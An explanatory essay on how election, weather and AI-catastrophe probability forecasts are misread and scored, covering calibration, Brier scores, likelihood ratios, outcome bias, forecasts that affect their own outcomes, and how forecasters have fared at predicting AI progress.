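# What misread election and weather forecasts teach about communicating AI risk estimates

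## What a probability forecast says, and how it gets misread

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain. Weather services have published these forecasts for decades, and news organizations now publish them before every US presidential election. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and executives have begun to estimate the probability that advanced AI kills everyone or causes a comparable disaster. Most people see all three kinds of forecast in the press, and many misunderstand what the forecasters meant.

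The best-known case is the 2016 US presidential election. On election day, the final forecast from FiveThirtyEight, a website run by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and Donald Trump 28.6%, as The Independent reported in *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. The New York Times gave Clinton 85% and HuffPost gave her 98%. After Trump won, pundits blamed the pollsters and forecasters and announced "the death of data", according to the Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017). A columnist for Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that Trump had "made a mockery" of the forecasters, and named Silver alongside rivals who had been far more confident.

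### What 71% meant

FiveThirtyEight got its 71% by running a model of the election many times and counting how often Clinton won, as Crane and Martin (2017) explain in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. Given the polls and the model's assumptions, Clinton was the favorite, about two and a half times as likely to win as Trump. Trump's chance was still slightly better than the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which happens often. FiveThirtyEight did not claim that Clinton would win, and the 71% was not an estimate of her margin.

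The number also depended on the model. The statisticians Crane and Martin point out that the simulated elections came from an idealized model and that nobody can rerun the real one. They fault the forecasters for publishing percentages that left out their uncertainty about whether their models were right, and for never explaining clearly how to read those percentages. On October 24, with Clinton at 83% to 85%, Silver wrote that she would "probably" become president. On November 8, with Clinton down to 72%, he wrote that she would "most likely" win, which is, if anything, a stronger phrase.

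Verbal probabilities, such as "probably" and "most likely", express chances in words instead of numbers. Weather forecasters use them too. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, uses "slight chance" for a 20% chance of rain. Few readers know such definitions, so they supply their own numbers. The National Research Council warned in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) that people's interpretations of "possible" cover most of the range from 0% to 100%.

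A point forecast gives a single predicted value, such as a flood crest of 49 feet, with no stated uncertainty. It looks more precise than a probability and can be more misleading. Before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1997, the National Weather Service issued two figures for the expected height of the water, without a margin of error. According to the National Research Council, residents generally did not realize that a much higher flood was possible, and the river rose several feet above the forecast. The error was within the normal range for such forecasts, which forecasters could have published but did not.

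Calibration is the match between stated chances and results. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when she gives a 20% chance, and so on. Nobody can check calibration from a single forecast, because if an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster could still be well or badly calibrated.

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) is the probability of X. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization among the outcomes that people count as doom. It adds that there is no standard method for calculating the number and no historical record to draw on. Each figure reflects one person's judgment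 of things like how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make AI do what its designers intend. AI risk estimates also include probabilities from surveys and organized forecasting exercises.

### Four misreadings

The simplest mistake is to round a likely outcome up to a certain one, so that "Clinton has a 71% chance" becomes "Clinton is going to win". Silver complained to CNN that people had heard that Clinton was ahead in the polls and ignored the word "narrowly" (*Nate Silver*, 2017). *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman et al., 2020) suggests that people round because it can be easier than forming a clear idea of what a 70% chance means. Sometimes journalists round the number before readers see it. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig et al., 2005), an Italian meteorologist says that when he and his colleagues supply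 percentages, reporters turn them into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

Readers can't round a forecast of exactly 50% to a yes or a no, and some conclude that the forecaster has avoided the question. That happened in 2024, when Silver's final forecast was 50-50. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares him to a bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams because that is the bookmaker's best estimate. With AI, readers may more often round down, because many risk estimates are well below 50% and a reader who hears "10%" can easily take it to mean "won't happen".

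A second mistake, specific to elections, is to read a candidate's win probability (the chance of winning) as a vote share (the percentage of votes received). A reader who makes this mistake sees "Clinton 71%" and pictures seven in ten voters choosing Clinton. Gelman and colleagues point out that a 60% vote share is a landslide, while a 60% win probability means the race is close to a tie.

Their worked example shows why. On September 1, 2020, the forecast that two of them had helped build for The Economist gave Joe Biden 54% of the two-party vote and an 87% chance of winning. Suppose that Biden needed 51.7% of the national vote to win, because of the way the Electoral College weights the states, and that the forecast of his share had a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of 2 points. His expected share was then 2.3 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, above what he needed,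 which gives a win probability of 87.5% under a normal curve. If his expected share were half a point lower, the win probability would fall to about 82%. If instead the typical error were 3 points, it would fall below 80% with no change in expected votes. A small lead can therefore produce a large win probability even when a small polling error could erase that lead.

AI risk estimates involve no vote share, but readers could similarly confuse how likely a disaster is with how big it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A 10% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that a tenth of humanity dies have the same expected number of deaths. But they are very different forecasts, because in the first the most likely result by far is that nobody dies.

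People often misread a "30% chance of rain" because they do not know what the 30% is a percentage of. Some think it will rain for 30% of the day, others over 30% of the area. The National Weather Service explains in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* that the forecast officially means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at a particular point during a stated period, usually twelve hours. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities, New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, worded as rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Anyone who takes the 30% as a share of the day or the area believes that it will certainly rain somewhere.

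Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases to which the percentage applies. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose naming the class every time. For a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, that means explaining that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this forecast.

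That cure is not available for AI, because there is no set of worlds like this one, each with advanced AI, in which to count catastrophes. A speaker can still name the event, the period and the assumptions, but speakers often leave these out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. His figure, quoted in full in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), covers both failures of the AI itself and trouble that comes from people, organizations and nation states. The same work cites a figure of 50% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, from a list of estimates of human extinction through loss of control over AI. The two numbers may well answer different questions, though side by side they look like a disagreement about one event. *Examining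 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that even the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in an article on the subject, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably.

Some of the pedestrians in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. This misreading is odd for rain but easy to make for AI, where many of the numbers come from surveys of experts. If the typical expert in a survey gives a 5% chance of extinction, that doesn't mean 5% of the experts expect extinction.

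Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything that the decision maker knew. People apply it to forecasts when they say "Trump won, so the 71% was wrong". *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) introduced the term and described a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and give him five more years of life, but carried an 8% risk of death. Subjects rated the decision to operate more highly when the man lived than when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. The original experiment had 20 subjects, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect with 692. Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A person can remember the 71% correctly and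 still blame the forecaster because Clinton lost. Silver told the Harvard Gazette that forecasters are judged this way in politics: "if anything less than 50 percent happens, you're wrong".

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a result can fairly count against a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when it belongs to a run of similar cases. The forecaster's confidence also matters. Silver said that anyone who had given Trump a 1% chance deserved a damaged reputation, which is reasonable, since a 1% event should happen about once in a hundred tries. Forecasts in the middle of the range are harder to judge by their outcomes, because a forecaster who said 71% can always reply that she gave the other side 29%, whether or not she is a good forecaster. Crane and Martin conclude that people should judge a forecast before the result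 is in, by asking whether the data were relevant, the model sound and the meaning of the number clear. They criticize both those who declared after the election that Silver had been right and those who blamed the polls.

### Three kinds of event

How much harm these misreadings do, and whether anyone can correct them later, depends on what is being forecast.

| | Rain | US presidential election | AI catastrophe |
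|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the event repeat? | Daily, in thousands of places | Every four years | It has never happened, and extinction could happen only once |
| How soon does the answer come? | Within hours or days | On a known date, at most months away | No set date; perhaps decades, perhaps never |
| Is there a track record? | Yes, a very long one | A thin one | None for the event itself |
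| Can the forecast change the outcome? | No, though it can change the damage | Possibly, through turnout and campaigning | Yes, and many forecasters hope it will |

Someone who misunderstands a rain forecast gets another one the next day and can, in principle, learn from experience. People get far less practice with election forecasts. Gelman and colleagues note that a 1-in-20 event should come up only once in 80 years of presidential elections. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that there are too few results to show whether the forecasters have any special skill.

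AI risk estimates are even harder to check when they concern extinction. An estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 will be settled by 2100 at the latest, but anyone alive to check it will find that extinction did not happen. Forecasters who said 1% and forecasters who said 40% all considered that the likelier result, so it will do little to show whose estimate was better. Yet a public prone to outcome bias will see each year without a catastrophe as evidence against the forecasters who gave higher numbers. Survivors could check estimates of lesser catastrophes, which is one more reason to state which event an estimate covers.

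The bottom row of the table raises a different difficulty, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, says that election forecasts influence voters, parties, campaigns and investors. Research that the Annenberg School for Communication describes in *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* suggests that a lopsided forecast can keep some people from voting, though the researchers could not tie this to the 2016 result. People often give AI risk estimates in order to change the outcome. One reader of *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that p(doom) is not conditioned on anything people do about the risk, so it comes across as a constant of nature. A conditional forecast, meaning a probability that holds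 only if something else is true, would partly answer this objection. It could give one figure with effective regulation and another without it. Even then, if a high estimate led governments to act and no catastrophe followed, it would be very hard to tell whether the warning had worked or had never been needed.

The table shows which lessons from weather and elections are likely to carry over to AI. Evidence about how people read numbers and words is the most likely to transfer, because there is little reason to expect rounding, confusion about what a percentage refers to, or outcome bias to disappear when the subject changes. Lessons that depend on a record of checked forecasts are much less certain to apply, because nobody who estimates the risk of extinction has a record comparable to a weather service's years of rainy and dry days.

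## How many outcomes it takes to judge a forecaster

Meteorologists often sum up a weather service's record with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. To score one forecast, take the stated probability as a fraction, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (f − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability and x is each result. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the results.

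Good calibration alone doesn't earn a good score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, and she scores 0.21. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 80% on two days out of every seven and 10% on the other five. He gets a better score, 0.11, because his forecasts have more sharpness, meaning they are closer to 0% or 100%. Sharpness only helps a forecaster who puts the high numbers on the right days. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) points out that perfectly sharp forecasts can easily be very inaccurate.

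Brown shows how to split the score into three parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency after each forecast is from its overall frequency, so larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is greatest when it happens half the time. Both forecasters in the imaginary town have a reliability term of 0 and an uncertainty term of 0.21. The second scores better because his resolution is 0.10 and hers is 0.

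Forecasters can do better on one part of the Brier score while doing worse on another. Brown describes two people who forecast icing conditions for aircraft. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead were well calibrated. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours were too high, and when they gave a 50% chance of icing, it occurred only about a quarter of the time. The short-range forecasts still got the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21. They separated icy conditions from safe ones somewhat better, but the task was also easier, because icing occurred in 35% of the short-range cases and 52% of the longer-range ones, which made the uncertainty term lower.

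This kind of analysis needs many forecasts, sorted by the probability the forecaster gave.

### One upset and one expected win

FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning in 2016, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.714², or about 0.51. HuffPost gave her 98% and scored 0.96. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a 50-50 forecast would have received.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the election result favored one forecast over another. It is the probability one forecast gave the result divided by the probability the other gave it. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump 28.6% and HuffPost gave him 2%, so the ratio is about 14 to 1. A person who had found the two forecasts equally believable on the morning of the election should have favored FiveThirtyEight's by 14 to 1 the next day. But The New York Times had given Trump 15%, so the ratio between FiveThirtyEight and the Times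 is only 1.9 to 1. The imaginary person who said 50-50 beats FiveThirtyEight by 1.7 to 1. The upset was therefore strong evidence against near-certain forecasts but weak evidence for ranking the others.

We learn much less about forecasters when the favorite wins. Democrats took the House of Representatives in November 2026, as every major forecaster had expected. Morris (2026) published a scoreboard two days later in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. The last column below adds the likelihood ratio between the top forecast and each of the others.

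| Forecaster or market | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | FiftyPlusOne's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 1.04 to 1 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 1.04 to 1 |
| The Economist | 92–93% | 0.005 | 1.05–1.07 to 1 |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.006 | 1.05–1.07 to 1 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 1.10 to 1 |
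| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 1.17 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio of 1.17 is very weak evidence that FiftyPlusOne is a better forecaster than Decision Desk HQ. It is a better guide than the Brier scores, which exaggerate the difference: Decision Desk HQ's is more than 80 times as large as FiftyPlusOne's.

Morris's own forecast, FiftyPlusOne, is at the top of the table. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, but he chose which measures to include. Across six measures, he ranks FiftyPlusOne second overall, behind Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's current site. Morris concedes that very small differences in modeling could have put any of these forecasters first. He also writes, mistakenly, that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 84% scores about 0.13 on average, because the other side wins 16% of the time.

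When the favorite wins a single election, the forecaster who was most confident in that outcome always gets the best score. Someone who had declared a Democratic House 100% certain would have received a perfect 0. Suppose the true chance was 84%, so that Decision Desk HQ had it exactly right and FiftyPlusOne was badly overconfident. FiftyPlusOne would still get the better score 84% of the time. In the other 16%, it would score 0.96 against Decision Desk HQ's 0.71. Only over many elections would those occasional heavy penalties leave FiftyPlusOne with the worse average, about 0.15 against 0.13.

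The Senate race was closer, so its outcome was a little more informative. Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the chamber, FiftyPlusOne gave them 79%, and The Economist gave them about 50%. Democrats won, which favors Silver Bulletin over The Economist by about 1.6 to 1.

### Decades of presidential elections

Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections it would take to judge a forecaster, making assumptions that favor forecasters at every step. They first compared a forecaster with a pundit who flips a coin, and asked how many elections it takes before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more of them correctly. They assumed that the forecaster has the same chance of picking the winner every time, that the pundit knows nothing of the forecaster's work, and that each election is independent of the last.

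Judging a forecaster who is right 95% of the time takes 6 presidential elections, or 24 years. FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts had favored the winner in three of the previous four elections. At that 75% success rate, it takes 24 elections, or 96 years. At 55%, it takes 559 elections, or more than 2,000 years.

The next test scores forecasters on giving the right probability rather than on picking winners. The favorite has a true 89% chance in every election, and an ideal forecaster, called the oracle, always says 89%. The oracle needs 28 years to reliably beat someone who always says 50%. Against a rival who says 80% it needs 492 years, and against one who says 85% it needs 2,588. Forecasters in a real campaign often disagree by about that much.

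Each state votes separately, so a presidential election provides more than fifty contests to score, but telling forecasters apart would still take decades. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, used it to simulate long sequences of elections, and measured how long it took to distinguish its forecast from four others. Using state-level Brier scores, it took between 56 and 88 years. Using how closely each forecast matched the Electoral College total, it took at least 116 years, and on one measure The Economist's forecast was still indistinguishable from the truth after 4,000. Real elections would take longer, because in the simulation neither the polls nor the country's politics ever change.

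States add so little because forecasters tend to miss them together. If polls undercount Republicans in Wisconsin, they probably do so in Michigan as well. Grimmer and colleagues give a simple formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, meaning how much the measurement could be off through luck:

Variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

When a forecaster's errors in different states are correlated, adding more states reduces only part of the uncertainty about the forecaster's accuracy. Only more elections can reduce the rest. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 51 state contests provide about as much information as five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two.

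The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build The Economist's forecasts, replied to the paper on his blog, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* He thinks the comparison with a coin flip ignores most of the evidence because it counts only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984 and 1996 they could see months ahead that the race was lopsided, and a pundit who called those elections 50-50 would have looked ridiculous after just one. Morris, in comments that Gelman published, added that a coin flipper doesn't know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. He proposed comparing forecasters with a better-informed guesser, who assumes that each state will probably vote as it did last time.

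Grimmer and colleagues replied that comparing a forecaster with a better baseline than a coin flip would only increase the time needed to judge them. They also stood by their calculation that a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time would have shown by 2028 that they were better than a coin flip.

Gelman has the stronger argument about coins. Vote margins show fairly quickly that election forecasters know something, but they help much less in judging the probabilities that the public reads. As in the 2020 Biden example, assuming a slightly larger typical error lowers the favorite's win probability without changing the expected vote. Two forecasters could therefore predict the same margin every time and publish quite different chances of winning, and it would take many elections to learn which had the size of the errors right. Gelman agrees with his critics on this. He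 says that results can rule out a really bad forecast, such as 99% for Clinton, but that it is essentially impossible to choose between reasonable forecasts by their accuracy.

In 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote than forecasts based on fundamentals, such as the state of the economy. In 2016 and 2020, the fundamentals forecasts came closer. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that over all four elections, the two methods had average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

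Counting days adds even less evidence than counting states. Morris reports that from August 1 to the 2026 election, FiftyPlusOne's forecast for control of each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days. But one result decided all 95 House comparisons. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did every day, so it would have lost on all 95 days if Republicans had won the House instead.

Forecasters who answer many separate questions are easier to judge. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between professional human forecasters and AI bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the humans won three of the tournaments in 2024 and 2025 by 11 to 20 points per question, each time by more than luck could easily explain. In summer 2026 they led by only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the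 time. So a few months of varied questions can reveal a large difference in skill, but not a small one. Larger collections of questions can test calibration across whole subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

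### Forecasts that change before the result

One test of a forecaster doesn't require waiting for the outcome. A forecast should change when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will go next. If a forecaster says 60% today and already expects to say 70% next week, she should say 70% now. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), Gelman describes a sound forecast as a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything known today, equals its present value.

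Large reversals should therefore be rare. Gelman gives the example of a candidate whose chances fall from 90% to below 10%. Once a sound forecast reaches 90%, it can later drop to 10% at most one time in nine. If it did so more often, the candidate would lose more than the 10% of races that the forecast allowed for. A forecaster whose estimates regularly fall that far is reacting too strongly to each new poll. Clinton's drop from about 85% to 71% in the last two weeks of the 2016 campaign was not unusual by this standard.

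A forecast that moves a little in the same direction every year also fails the test, because anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next revision.

### What a safe century would show

Suppose one group of forecasters puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, which is about as far apart as some real groups have been. If humanity survives, the first group will have given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 75%, a likelihood ratio of 1.33 to 1. Someone who had thought both groups equally likely to be right would then favor the first by only 57% to 43%, and would have waited until 2100 to learn that much. It would take more than nine centuries in a row without extinction to provide as much evidence as the 2016 election did about FiveThirtyEight and HuffPost.

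Extinction would be far stronger evidence, favoring the second group's higher estimate by 250 to 1, but nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Any comparison that people survive to make will therefore favor the lower estimate, even if the higher one was more reasonable.

Quiet years before 2100 have the same effect in smaller steps. If the second group thinks the danger is spread fairly evenly over the century, it should lower its figure a little each year that nothing happens. The forecast can still be a martingale, with no predictable drift, because its expected value covers every possible future, including the few in which the figure jumps to 100%. It can look as if it drifts because the people who are around to watch it only ever see it decline.

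The choice between the two figures affects what a government should do long before anyone can tell which group forecasts better. In Brown's simple model of protection against bad weather, protecting costs C and being caught unprotected costs L, so protection pays whenever the chance of bad weather is higher than C/L. Suppose a safeguard against AI would cost 1% of the loss it prevents. A government that believes the 25% figure should pay for it, and one that believes the 0.1% figure should not.

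### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

In that model, protection has no effect on the weather. Boarding up windows doesn't change a hurricane's path, so the forecaster can still find out whether her 30% forecast was any good. Voters and governments, however, can change the event being forecast.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found in *Projecting Confidence* that election forecasts can lower turnout. If the people who stay home mostly support the favorite, the forecast lowers the favorite's chances. In a close race, it could help cause an upset that would discredit the forecast.

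A warning about AI is meant to help prevent the outcome it describes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, which alarms governments into agreeing on strict controls, and the controls work. The century passes safely, and her Brier score is 0.06, worse than the near-0 score of someone who said 0.1%. Yet she may have been right about the world as it stood when she made the forecast. She assumed that governments would do little, and they didn't, so the result doesn't test her forecast.

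But a bad forecaster can give the same explanation. A forecaster can make it more believable by saying beforehand which policies she is assuming and how much each safeguard would lower her estimate. Others can then at least check whether the safeguards came into force.

Even a conditional forecast may not show what a policy does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer might be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists. Forecasts about AI regulation could have the same problem. Governments seem most likely to impose strict rules after a frightening accident, so a good forecaster might give a higher chance of catastrophe with strict rules than without them, even if she thinks the rules help.

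Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, are using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI forecasters can tell a cause from a coincidence. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but thinks the game can give some early evidence.

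### How AI forecasters have scored so far

Since the extinction estimates can't be scored, researchers have checked how well the same people forecast questions that resolve sooner. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

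Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the chances they gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows are standard tests for language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
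| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but that would be decisive only if the questions were independent. They are correlated, like the election results in Wisconsin and Michigan. A person who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all four, so the results are more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

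On climate technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a rule of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but didn't beat extending the trend.

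Newer results are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected 88% on a test of fixing software and 62% on a cybersecurity test, and the results were 81% and 82%. They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

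Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year. AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey, had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. One miss at 5% proves little, but sound forecasts shouldn't miss in the same direction every year.

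Not everyone has underestimated AI progress, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts were closer, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and in July they raised that to about 75%. Naam (2026) is much more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating from data from inside OpenAI and Google that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably complete by a factor of more than 100. A forecaster can evidently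 underestimate progress in mathematics while overestimating it in office work in the same year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, these scores don't help to choose between 0.1% and 25%. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the best forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the worst. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, the answers to those were related, and the groups differed little in accuracy. A real link between skill and risk estimates could easily fail to show up. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected that later.

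The scores can still help us judge someone's reasons. If a forecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance because she thought very capable AI was generations away, the last few years should have made her less confident. But if her reason was that she expects people to keep such systems under control, an AI's gold medal in mathematics is hardly evidence either way. Surveys that record only the probability don't show which reason a forecaster had.

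Whether AI ends in catastrophe also depends partly on what governments and companies do, but most of the AI questions scored so far have been about what the models can do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made in 2021 about the years up to 2026. His technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't, such as a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that politics, economics and international relations will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that a good record on technical trends is little help in predicting them. The argument is short and rests on a couple of examples.

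Forecasters will have more results to check in 2030, when the next batch of tournament questions resolves, if the questions are worded precisely enough. Many older forecasts can't be scored because their wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1964, which predicted a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether the early internet counts depends on what "wide" means. One of the tournament's questions avoids this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1.

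## How weather services learned to publish probabilities

Weather forecasters seldom wait long for results. An office that issues four rain forecasts a day collects more scored forecasts in a month than there have been US presidential elections. Murphy and Winkler (1984), in *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, call their field unique because it has very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have checked in detail.

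Calibration, skill and public understanding are separate achievements, though people often confuse them. Skill means beating a simple baseline, such as the average chance of rain for the time of year. Public understanding means that people who hear "30%" know what it is a chance of. The long operational record is strong evidence that weather forecasters are well calibrated on rain, and good evidence that they have skill a day or so ahead. We can't tell from it whether the public understands the forecasts, because it covers only what was forecast and whether it rained.

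### Trials before 1965

*Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting* (Glahn, 2013) reports that Cleveland Abbe began issuing forecasts for the US government in 1871 under the title "Weather Synopses and Probabilities". These forecasts did not yet include percentages. Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that parts of the argument for expressing uncertainty are older. By 1920 the Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was giving farmers and others in the Pecos Valley numerical chances of rain.

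Most forecasts stayed yes-or-no for another forty years. Stallard suggests in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that this was partly because forecasters wanted to avoid criticism. Too often they said flatly that it would or wouldn't rain when they couldn't know. When they did hedge, they used the same words to mean different things. Some said "chance" when they thought rain was 50% likely, and others when they thought it was less than 20% likely.

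A few offices tried numbers anyway. Forecasters in Salt Lake City attached confidence ratings to their forecasts in the winter of 1949–50. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company in Hartford, Connecticut, began publishing rain probabilities in 1955. The Weather Bureau followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. After four winters of results from San Francisco, a Bureau meteorologist concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead.

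The most thorough of these local trials ran in Philadelphia from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty at the airport office gave a percentage chance of measurable rain or snow there. Stallard, who worked in the office, compared those percentages with what happened. The lead times in the table count from the hour of the weather charts the forecaster used.

| Stated chance | How often it rained, 12–24 hours ahead | How often it rained, 36–48 hours ahead |
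|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 30% | 33% | 34% |
| 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 52% | 31% |
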